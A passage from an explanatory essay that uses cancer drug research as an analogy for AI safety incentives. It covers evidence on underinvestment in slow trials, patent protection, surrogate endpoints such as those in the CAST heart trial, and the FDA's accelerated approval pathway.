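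Groups with better survival had fewer trials. Each additional ten percentage points of five-year survival was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, or about 11 percent fewer after adjusting for the number of patients. The link also appeared across stages of the same cancer, across different cancers at the same stage, and among cancers that had not spread. At the extremes, the registry holds more than 17,000 trials for recurrent cancers, which have come back after treatment and usually kill quickly, and about 500 trials aimed at preventing cancer.

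More recent counts for prostate cancer show a similar slant. *Vulnerability index impacts distribution of prostate cancer clinical trials* covers 884 American trials between 2019 and 2025, of which 60 percent included patients whose cancer had spread and 28 percent included patients with localized disease. Universities sponsored most of these trials, so the slant is not confined to companies.

These counts alone don't show that companies neglect slow research. First, the gap may have other causes. Treatments for early-stage cancers may be harder to improve on, or patients close to death may be willing to pay more for a new drug. Second, even if the long wait does deter research, this is a distortion only if it deters companies more than it would deter a public planner. Budish and colleagues ran one test for each problem.

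They count trials rather than money spent, and neither test corrects for this. A trial in patients who rarely die usually needs more people and more years than one in patients who die soon, so measuring spending might show a weaker slant.

### Blood cancers

In leukaemias and lymphomas, doctors can tell from blood cell counts and bone marrow whether a drug has put the disease into remission. The FDA accepts these results as surrogate endpoints, and scientists generally agree that the results track survival closely in these cancers. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) explains that a trial in a mild leukaemia therefore need not run longer than a trial in a deadly one. The shortage of trials should disappear in blood cancers if long waits cause it, but there is no obvious reason why it should if the cause is weak demand or difficult science.

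The link between higher survival rates and fewer trials did disappear in blood cancers. There, a survival rate ten percentage points higher went with about 12 percent more trials, compared with about 11 percent fewer in other cancers. At equal survival rates, blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers.

Among the 39 drug approvals for which Budish and colleagues could find the details, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53 percent of the rest. Because surrogates had already shortened many of the other trials, comparing the two groups may understate the effect of a full switch to surrogates.

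Budish and colleagues have decent evidence that blood cancers don't attract more trials simply because they are easier to study. If they were easier across the board, the deadliest blood cancers would attract more trials than equally deadly cancers of other organs, but the numbers were about the same. Surrogates should make little difference in these cancers, because trials are short with or without them. This comparison doesn't rule out a scientific advantage specific to the milder blood cancers. The results also don't quite fit the theory, which predicts that the negative link between survival time and the number of trials should vanish for blood cancers, not turn positive as it did. That may be because patients who live longer buy more of a drug, but it might also reflect something unusual about a small set of diseases.

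Budish and colleagues estimate from the same comparison that cutting the lag by one year raises research by 7 to 23 percent. The comparison covers all trials, including public ones, although the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, describes the differences between cancers as differences in private investment. Because public trials are included, the comparison can show that long waits discourage research, but not that companies overreact to them.

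Trials can also be shortened in ways other than using surrogates. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy Designation, a programme meant to speed up promising drugs for serious diseases. The designation cut clinical development time by 23 percent, with no detectable effect on how safe the drugs later proved. The lag therefore depends partly on how companies and regulators run trials. But Chandra and colleagues did not measure whether companies started more projects as a result of the faster development.

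### Company money and public money

To test for a distortion, Budish and colleagues compare publicly funded trials with company-funded ones. A five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer company-funded trials, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. They describe the association for company-funded trials as 35 percent larger, but that figure divides the difference by the 13 percent drop in company-funded trials. Measured against the 8.6 percent drop in publicly funded trials, it is about 50 percent larger.

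By these estimates, a group of patients with 80 percent survival gets about 60 percent as many public trials as a group with 20 percent survival, and about 46 percent as many company trials. The patient groups in the two prostate trials had these survival rates.

Company research favors quicker projects more than public research does, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But public research also favors them, about two-thirds as strongly, so the profit motive does not explain most of the pattern. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI safety by comparing companies with an ideal rather than with universities and governments.

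The gap between companies and public funders accurately measures distortion only if public funders choose as society would want. They may deliberately support what companies avoid, which would make the gap overstate the distortion. But many public trials test new uses of drugs that companies have already developed. Those trials are limited by companies' earlier choices, which makes the gap understate the distortion. Budish and colleagues raise both possibilities and cannot say which matters more.

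The sponsor data are also incomplete, since about half the trials in the registry do not report who paid. Roughly a quarter of the rest were privately funded, but Budish and colleagues suspect that public trials are more likely to report their funding. Other counts suggest that the true share is close to a quarter. *Quantifying geographical accessibility to cancer clinical trials in different income landscapes* (2022) found 951 industry-funded trials and 2,981 publicly funded ones worldwide in 2019, which puts the private share at 24 percent. *Sponsorship of oncology clinical trials in the United States* found that industry sponsored 31 percent of 18,431 trials.

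The comparison can hold even if the overall share is wrong. It would be biased if companies left their sponsorship unreported more often in trials of long-lived patients than in trials of short-lived ones. Budish and colleagues see no reason to expect that difference, but they can't check for it.

The trial lengths in their data are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies also run the same kind of trial faster. Of about 120 trials that ran for more than 20 years and named a sponsor, essentially all were public. (Six private trials were listed as lasting over 60 years, which looks like a typing error.) The theory predicts this, since a US patent lasts 20 years. But *Trial Sponsorship and Time to Reporting* covered 319 large trials in patients whose cancer had spread, and found that trials with industry money reported their main result a median of 31 months after enrolment closed.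 Those without it took 40 months, although there were only 32 of them. Some of the difference in trial length therefore comes from how quickly sponsors work, not from which projects they pick. The comparison by survival rate avoids this problem because it classifies trials by their patients rather than by how long they ran.

### Six products that prevent cancer

Any bias against slow research should hurt prevention most, because a trial may have to wait for healthy people to fall ill. Budish and colleagues examined the history of all six products on a 2011 list of FDA approvals for cancer prevention.

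| Product | Cancer it is meant to prevent | What made approval possible |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | Bladder cancer | Mainly public money |
| Tamoxifen | Breast cancer | Mainly public money |
| Cervical cancer vaccines | Cervical cancer | A surrogate endpoint |
| Celecoxib | Cancers linked to an inherited bowel condition | A surrogate endpoint |
| Diclofenac | Squamous cell cancers | A surrogate endpoint |
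| Photofrin | Cancer of the oesophagus | A surrogate endpoint |

No company had brought a cancer prevention product to market by paying for a trial that waited to see who developed cancer. Tamoxifen was already sold as a breast cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could also prevent the disease in women at high risk, which led to its approval for that use in 1998. The makers of the cervical cancer vaccines did not have to wait for tumours because the FDA accepted evidence that vaccination prevented infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes the disease.

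Six cases is a small sample, and we can't tell from a list of successes how many preventive drugs failed for scientific reasons. Still, four of the six reached the market without relying mainly on public funding, so companies were evidently willing to work on prevention once they had something quick to measure. The HPV vaccines are the most encouraging case because companies needed only a few years' evidence to sell them, even though the benefit was decades away.

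### What the missing research might have cost

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life faster trials might have saved. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved in both mild and deadly blood cancers, while in other cancers the gains were concentrated in the deadly ones. They asked what would have happened if survival gains in the other cancers had followed the same pattern as in blood cancers.

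On average, five-year survival in those cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher by 2003. In the data, a rise from 0 to 100 percent in five-year survival corresponds to 8.1 extra years of life, so 13.2 points corresponds to about 1.07 years per patient. For all Americans diagnosed with one of these cancers in 2003, that adds up to about 890,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss for that year's patients alone is $89 billion.

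The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. That interval covers only statistical error, not the possibility that blood cancers are a poor guide to how other cancers would have fared with shorter trials.

Budish and colleagues warn that the 890,000 years do not measure the distortion from commercial incentives. Shorter trials would also lead a public planner to do more research, and they would bring every successful drug to patients sooner. The figure includes both benefits, though neither depends on companies making bad choices. It is better read as the total harm from slow evidence. Commercial incentives account for a smaller part, which nobody has estimated.

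### Patents or impatience?

The extra tilt in company research has two possible explanations in the model: patents that run out during testing, and short-termism. Budish and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between them. The difference matters for drug companies because longer patents would not fix short-termism, and it matters for AI because patents matter little there. Even a perfectly patient company would turn down a drug whose patent would expire before the drug could go on sale. Medical Xpress (2015) quotes Williams as saying that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face.

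Budish, Roin and Williams have put their data in a public archive, but no independent re-analysis seems to have appeared. Later studies, most of them about protection from copying, have tested parts of the argument on other data.

Gaessler and Wagner (2019), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, studied what happens when a drug loses its patent partway through development. In Europe, rivals can challenge a patent after the patent office grants it. If the challenge succeeds, makers of copies still cannot use the drug's trial data for a fixed period after approval, but the drug's total protection is often shorter. The researchers followed 920 drug candidates in 2,788 projects, each testing one drug against one disease.

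Gaessler and Wagner found that losing one year of patent protection lowered a drug's likelihood of approval by about 3.5 percent, against an overall approval rate of 30.5 percent. Simply comparing drugs that lost protection with drugs that kept it would mislead, because companies probably fight harder for the patents on their most promising drugs. The study therefore used only differences in protection that arose from who heard the challenge to the patent. A patent is more likely to survive if the examiner who first granted it takes part in the hearing, and whether that happens is unrelated to how good the drug is. Companies mostly dropped the affected projects straight after the ruling. The response was strongest early in development, when companies had spent less, and among large companies, which had other drugs to turn to.

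This is good evidence for the patent explanation, because the time the maker could expect to sell the drug without competition had changed, while the drug and the length of its trials had not. One year of protection has a modest effect, but a trial that lasts fifteen years longer than another uses up many years of protection.

Governments can also lengthen a drug's protection from competition. In 2012, the American GAIN Act extended it from the usual five years after approval to ten for certain new antibiotics and antifungal drugs. In *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Kong and Zhao (2025) compared these drugs with antivirals and vaccines, which did not qualify. They found that patents rose by nearly 50 percent and, after a delay, laboratory and animal studies rose by 33 percent. Among drugs already in human testing, the number of new phase 3 trials (the large final ones)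 rose by about 85 percent.

The effects were larger for drugs with older patents, which had used up much of their protection before reaching the market, as drugs with long trials do. This is more telling than the unsurprising finding that companies do more when the reward grows. Other researchers have called antibiotic innovation since the law disappointing because few of the new drugs work in a new way. Kong and Zhao reply that this standard leaves out useful combinations and new uses of old drugs.

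*Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. It studied research into new uses for existing drugs and found that investment nearly stopped when companies could no longer enforce their rights over such uses. Public money can fill such a gap, as with tamoxifen, but only if a public funder takes an interest.

Evidence from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is weaker. The act lets Medicare, the US government's health insurer for older people, negotiate the prices of some drugs. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Postapproval Cancer Trials Fell After Inflation Reduction Act*, Medicare can select a small-molecule drug, typically a pill, after seven years and a biologic, a drug made from living cells, after eleven. A company that wants to test an approved drug against another cancer therefore has less time to profit from the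 result, especially if the drug is a pill. The National Pharmaceutical Council (2026), which the industry funds, compared trials of approved drugs before and after the act. According to Becaris Publishing's summary, company trials declined, and in cancer they fell more for small molecules than for biologics. Government-funded trials showed no similar significant decline.

The difference between pills and biologics fits the theory, but the council's method may have produced some of the overall decline. The council counted trials that began between July 2014 and June 2025 only if the drug had been approved by March 2026. A drug in a 2015 trial had about eleven years to win approval, while a drug in an early 2025 trial had little more than one. This rule would make recent trials look scarcer even if companies had changed nothing. Government trials may not be a reliable comparison, because the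 rule would affect them less if they mostly test drugs that were approved long ago.

Averages for marketed drugs seem to count against the patent explanation, but they leave out the drugs that companies abandoned because too little protection remained, and averages for best-sellers leave out even more. In *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited*, Morris and Kresh (2024) found that more than a hundred top-selling drugs had an average of 13.35 years of effective patent life. Durvasula and Ouellette found that the average time a drug spends without generic competition has barely changed in four decades. American law also gives back half a year of patent life for each year in clinical trials, but it adds at most five years and cannot extend patent life beyond 14 years after approval. The Budish model leaves out this extension, so it overstates the loss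 of protection for drugs with moderately long trials.

Companies can also reach early-stage patients indirectly, by winning approval for a drug in late-stage cancer, starting to sell it, and then testing it in earlier stages. Watts (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a study of 184 cancer drugs in which these follow-on approvals were often for earlier stages of disease. A company that starts with late-stage patients may therefore be running the quick trials first and the slow ones later. This approach helps only with drugs that work at both stages, and the patent keeps running in the meantime.

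There is much less evidence about impatience itself. A patient owner might also have made any of the choices that companies made in these later studies. The closest study Budish and colleagues could cite found that companies listed on the stock market do lower-quality research than privately held ones, but it didn't directly measure how long the research took to reach the market. Drug development therefore gives good reason to think that companies avoid slow projects when rivals will soon be free to copy the result, but much less reason to think that impatient investors alone would produce the same bias.

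## When can a quick measurement stand in for a slow medical outcome?

Companies invested in mild blood cancers and HPV vaccines, where a surrogate endpoint let them avoid most of the wait for final outcomes. Patients benefit from this investment only if a drug that improves the surrogate also improves the final outcome, such as how long they live. Quick AI safety tests raise the same problem, which medical researchers have studied for much longer.

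A *validated surrogate* is one that past trials have shown to predict a treatment's effect on the final outcome. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of LDL cholesterol, a fatty substance in the blood. The FDA accepts a drug's effect on LDL as evidence that the drug lowers the risk of heart attacks and similar events. Many surrogates have not been validated, and a close correlation with survival is not enough to validate them.

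### Why correlation is not enough

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 heart patients, 500 have frequent irregular heartbeats. Within a year, 20 percent of these patients die, compared with 10 percent of the others. A new drug stops the irregular beats in 400 of the 500. The number of lives the drug saves depends on why patients with irregular beats die more often.

If the beats cause the extra deaths, those 400 patients now face the lower risk, and total deaths fall from 150 to 110. If the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, the drug removes the sign but not the damage, and 150 people still die. If the drug is also toxic and adds five percentage points to everyone's risk, 200 people die.

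| Invented example, 1,000 patients per row | Deaths among patients with irregular beats | Deaths among patients without them | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 |
| Drug, if the beats cause the deaths | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 110 |
| Drug, if the beats are only a sign | 20 of 100 (20%) | 130 of 900 (14%) | 150 |
| Toxic drug, if the beats are only a sign | 25 of 100 (25%) | 175 of 900 (19%) | 200 |

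In every row, patients with irregular beats die more often than patients without them. A researcher who knew only this correlation could not tell the drug that saves 40 lives from the drug that causes 50 deaths.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard, which *Informed decision‐making* describes in a review of validation methods. Under his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, breaks this down into four conditions:

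1. The treatment improves the final outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the final outcome are correlated.
4. After the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the final outcome.

The fourth condition, the demanding one, is that two patients with the same surrogate result have the same prospects, whichever treatment they received. In the table, a patient without irregular beats who takes no drug has a 10 percent chance of dying. The surrogate meets the condition if the beats cause the deaths, because the chance is still 10 percent on the drug, but not if the beats are only a sign, because the chance then rises to 14 or 19 percent.

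Few surrogates could meet this standard, because most drugs affect the body in more than one way. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for reporting trials, describes it as important as a concept but of limited use in practice.

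The usual way of checking the fourth condition is also flawed. Researchers test whether the remaining effect is statistically significant, but it may fall short only because the trial is small, so a weak study makes a surrogate look better. A surrogate can meet the first condition only after somebody has shown that the treatment improves the final outcome, and by then nobody needs a surrogate for that treatment. The surrogate would be useful for judging the next treatment, but a single trial provides little evidence about that one.

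### Validation across many trials

*Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* names a second classical method, meta-analysis. Researchers collect randomised trials that tested similar treatments for the same disease and measured both the surrogate and the final outcome. For each trial, they calculate the treatment's effect on both measures and plot the two effects as a single point. They then fit a line through the points. If the points lie close to the line, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome well.

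To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in past trials each 10 percent cut in the risk of a cancer growing went with a 4 percent cut in the risk of death. A new drug that cuts the risk of growth by 30 percent should then cut the risk of death by about 12 percent. If the past trials followed this pattern closely, the margin of error might be plus or minus six percentage points, and the drug almost certainly helps. If they varied widely, the margin might be 20 points, so the effect could be anything from an 8 percent increase in the risk of death to a 32 percent cut. With that wider margin, the drug would have to cut the risk of growth by more than half before doctors could be confident that it extended life.

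In cancer, the usual surrogates have a weak to moderate link with survival or quality of life, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). Kaltenboeck and colleagues add that the strength of the link varies widely, both between cancers and between treatments for the same cancer.

A measurement that reliably predicts outcomes for one kind of treatment may not do so for another. Hormone therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, so many doctors expected it to protect women's hearts. When researchers tested it against a placebo, women on the therapy had more heart problems.

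Researchers have run large randomised trials in Alzheimer's disease of eight antibodies that clear amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from the brain. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the antibodies strongly reduced plaque, but only two showed any sign of slowing patients' mental decline. The FDA still lists plaque clearance as a possible surrogate, though it encourages companies to look for others.

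This method saves time only after others have run the many trials that validation requires, each long enough to measure the final outcome. A company that paid for those trials would produce a surrogate that its competitors could use too. Yet FDA officials regard developing surrogates as the companies' job. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also point out that the agency has no process for reconsidering a surrogate when a drug fails, and that confidentiality rules limit what it can share. In one exception they describe, Amicus Therapeutics gave Amryt Pharma the data from a failed trial of its cream for a rare skin disease, and Amryt used them to redesign its own trial and won approval.

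### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, irregular heartbeats looked like an excellent surrogate for sudden death after a heart attack. Patients who had many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats would prevent sudden deaths (Heart Rhythm Society, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, abstract).

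According to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began randomising patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. Before randomisation, each patient tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra heartbeats disappeared or became much rarer could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

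In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. Doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The final count in Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or one extra death for about every 21 people treated.

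The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers changed the design to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, in whom any benefit should have been easier to see. In August 1991 they stopped this part early, again because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat patients solely to suppress mild arrhythmias after a heart attack.

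Doctors would have struggled to notice the harm in their own practices. A doctor with 20 such patients on flecainide could expect one or two to die within ten months, which is unremarkable after a heart attack. Only comparison with a placebo group showed that about half of those deaths were avoidable. The wait for the final outcome was not very long, since the researchers had their answer on two of the drugs within two years.

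### How surrogates fail

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can mislead. DeMets still uses their scheme in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*.

1. **The surrogate is not part of how the disease does its harm.** Lowering a fever with ice does nothing to the infection behind it. Amyloid plaque may be a case of this, though researchers still disagree about its role.
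2. **The disease does harm by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that the surrogate measures.** The surrogate then makes the treatment look better than it is.
3. **The treatment works by a route that the surrogate misses.** Here the error goes the other way, and a company may abandon a good drug.
4. **The treatment has effects of its own, separate from the disease.** The CAST drugs suppressed mild arrhythmias but brought on fatal ones.

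More recent drugs have also failed because of side effects. In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it seemed to delay the cancer's growth. Four later trials failed to confirm any benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of a survival gain partly to deaths from the treatment. Voxelotor, a sickle cell drug, went on sale in 2019 after it raised patients' haemoglobin. Later data showed that people taking it had more of the painful crises the disease causes and a greater risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

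A surrogate predicts a drug's benefits but usually provides no information about its harms. Even if it predicted the intended effect perfectly, someone would still have to check for the drug's other effects.

### Which outcomes companies choose to measure

Trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive need more people, time and money. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming call this a powerful incentive to look for a quicker measurement.

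Companies seeking accelerated approval for cancer drugs have mostly measured tumour shrinkage rather than survival. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 133 key trials, 112 of which used *response rate*, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, as their main measure. Only two used survival. Ninety of the trials had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether the drug extended life, because nobody knows how long the same patients would have lived without it. Response rate is easier to interpret in such trials, since tumours seldom shrink on their own.

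All those drugs came through accelerated approval, which exists for drugs with surrogate evidence, so the high share is expected. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a more telling study in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, also based on surrogates. A regular approval doesn't automatically require the company to check the final outcome later. Eglovitch (2024), in *Study*, reports that drugs with the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy designation can also win traditional approval on a surrogate, often without any requirement for a follow-up study.

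Drug approvals also seem to be relying more on weaker trials, at least for some cancers. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers two decades of approvals. All 17 approvals in the earlier part of that period were based on large randomised trials, but 12 of the 50 in the later part were based on mid-stage trials without a comparison group.

A more serious worry is that a company might choose the endpoint after seeing the results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues tell several stories of this kind, and in some of them the regulator suggested the change:

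- The FDA's outside advisers voted against regular approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because the evidence of benefit to patients was inadequate. The agency then granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared plaque. Three advisers resigned.
- The FDA turned down elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, but suggested that the company try again with knee muscle strength as a surrogate. The drug won accelerated approval in September 2025. The company's chief executive said it had already submitted the strength data.
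- Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, failed on the main measure of its confirmatory trial. Some secondary measures, such as the time children took to stand up, had improved, and the FDA granted regular approval for children who could still walk.

A trial that records ten measures has a good chance of showing an improvement in at least one by luck, so a measure chosen afterwards is weaker evidence than the same measure chosen beforehand. In the Elevidys case, though, parents argued that standing up faster was a real benefit to their children, and they may have been right. These cases became well known because people fought over them, so they don't show how often companies or regulators change endpoints.

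These counts also don't compare companies with public funders, so they show that companies rely heavily on surrogates, but not that they do so more than a public planner would. Companies do have a clear incentive to, because they earn money from the day of approval whether or not the surrogate proves right, while society gains only if it does.

### Selling first and confirming later

The FDA created *accelerated approval* in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial*. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds, and can withdraw approval for that use if it fails. According to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals*, about 10 percent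 of new drugs have been approved this way, 80 percent of them for cancer.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one type of cancer. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10 (22 percent), and 7 were still undecided. The drug had been shown to lengthen patients' lives or improve their quality of life in only 20 of the 46 cases (43 percent), so the FDA converted at least nine approvals without such proof.

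Many drugs passed their confirmatory trial on another surrogate. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval between 2013 and 2023 that Liu and colleagues examined, 19 relied on survival, 21 on *progression-free survival* (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on tumour shrinkage. The FDA granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Cliff warns in the AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the agency gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because it then has more trouble getting further trials finished or removing the drug. Liu said in an interview with RAPS about drugs for other diseases that companies have little reason to study final outcomes after conversion, since the result might be negative.

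Later studies covering more drugs found much the same. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues counted 167 approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 61 percent had become regular approvals, 19 percent had ended in withdrawal and 20 percent were pending. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 102 conversions to regular approval. A third of the confirmatory trials showed longer survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement.

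These figures understate how many of the drugs work. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* objects that imatinib would count as a failure by Liu's standard. Imatinib made chronic myeloid leukaemia, once fatal, a manageable disease, but nobody has run a randomised trial to show that it extends life, and nobody will, because doctors could not justify withholding it. Trials can also miss a survival gain if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. The 43 percent is best read as the share of drugs proven to help patients, and some of the others probably help too.

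### How long confirmation takes

In the study by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, conversion to full approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal took 3.8 years. Conversion took 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

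The FDA approved pralatrexate, a lymphoma drug, in 2009, but the current confirmatory trial should finish only in 2030, 21 years later. No confirmatory trial was under way at approval, and doctors began to use the drug routinely. It passed to another manufacturer in 2019. Delays in confirming drugs are still common. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had missed their deadlines.

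The most effective drugs tend to produce evidence soonest. Drugs that extended survival won regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. A large benefit shows up sooner and in fewer patients, which would explain the gap without any deliberate delay. But a company with a disappointing drug also has a reason to delay. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a government estimate that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials had run past their original completion dates. Insurers suspect that some companies delay on purpose. Manufacturers concede that the incentive exists but say nearly all of them act in good faith, and the data on timing don't show which side is right.

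It is also unclear whether conversion is getting faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu and colleagues found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years among approvals from 2013 to 2017, but their sample is so small that a few drugs could change the figure. The other analysis may understate recent conversion times, because a drug approved in 2022 can appear among the conversions of 2024 only if its trial was quick. Both analyses found that withdrawals now happen much sooner than before.

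### Changes to the rules since 2022

After the dispute over aducanumab, Congress reformed the system in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can also remove a drug by a faster procedure, which seems to help. It took seven months to remove melphalan flufenamide, a blood cancer drug, compared with 11 months for bevacizumab and 30 for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. But these are the only three withdrawals that companies have contested.

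The FDA had become stricter before the law changed. It has withdrawn approval for 25 cancer uses since 2021, after only six between 1999 and 2021. By 2025 it had also issued guidance that a trial counts as "under way" only if patients have begun to enrol and the company has a realistic completion date and evidence of progress towards it. For cancer drugs, the FDA now prefers randomised trials and explains how one trial can serve both stages, with an early reading of the surrogate for accelerated approval and a later reading of the final outcome for conversion. The company still gets a quick result, and measuring the final outcome doesn't depend on a separate study that may never start.

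The FDA has been moving towards more flexibility for rare diseases. Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, reports that in October 2026 the agency announced plans to "reimagine" how it regulates these treatments. One analyst thought investors would find it easier to predict which drugs will win approval. More predictable rules could draw money into rare diseases, but they are difficult to set for drugs like elamipretide. Fewer than 150 living Americans have Barth syndrome, the disease it treats, and the company had planned to fund its confirmatory trial with money it would receive only after approval. Strictly requiring such trials to start before approval could keep the drug from patients, but with an exemption, nobody might ever test it properly.

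### What patients gain from early access

Naci and colleagues estimated the effects of selling cancer drugs before their benefits were confirmed. They studied 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020 and about 179,000 Medicare patients who received the drugs early. Early access gave those patients roughly 76,000 extra years of life in total. Only 45 percent of them received a drug with a proven survival benefit, so the gain averages about 11 months per patient in that group. Another 17 percent received a drug for a use that its maker later withdrew.

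Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 at which Budish and colleagues valued a life-year. The cost per life-year was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. A regulator that could identify the three best approvals in advance would get most of the benefit for far less money, but the surrogate results did not reliably distinguish them from the rest.

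The estimate may also be too low. It compares early access with later access to the same drugs, but some of those drugs might never have existed if companies had needed to wait for survival data before earning anything. Kaltenboeck and colleagues observe that accelerated approval lets small companies with little money start earning revenue sooner. This fits the evidence from blood cancers that a shorter wait attracts more research. The estimate should also include the years of life gained from those extra drugs, but nobody has counted them.

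### When a surrogate deserves trust

Before a surrogate stands in for a final outcome, randomised trials of similar treatments should have shown that larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. The treatments need to be similar because the link may not hold for one that works in a new way. Where no such trials exist, understanding the mechanism can partly make up for their absence. In the withdrawal study by Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, the odds of withdrawal for drugs aimed at a specific genetic feature of a tumour were about a quarter of those for other drugs.

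The effect on the surrogate should be large, so that patients can still benefit even if the surrogate predicts the outcome imperfectly. Drugs whose early results scored low on a standard scale of clinical benefit had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. The FDA approved eteplirsen, another treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, when patients' levels of a missing muscle protein had reached less than 1 percent of normal, although key FDA staff had thought that at least 10 percent would be needed to predict a benefit.

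Researchers should name the surrogate before they see the results, and somebody should look separately for harms the surrogate can't detect. The slow trial should be running before sales begin, and an authority should be able to stop sales if the trial fails.

How good a surrogate needs to be also depends on what patients stand to lose. A person with an untreatable cancer and a few months to live may sensibly accept a drug because it shrinks tumours in a third of patients. The people in CAST had mild symptoms or none, and more than 96 percent of those who didn't get the drugs survived the ten months.

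## How short are the time horizons of AI companies and their investors?

The first of the four claims is that companies or their investors look only a little way ahead. Evidence from drug development hardly tests this claim, because expiring patents could explain the bias there even if nobody were impatient. Economists have tested it in other industries by questioning executives and by comparing publicly traded companies with privately held ones.

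### Listed and private companies

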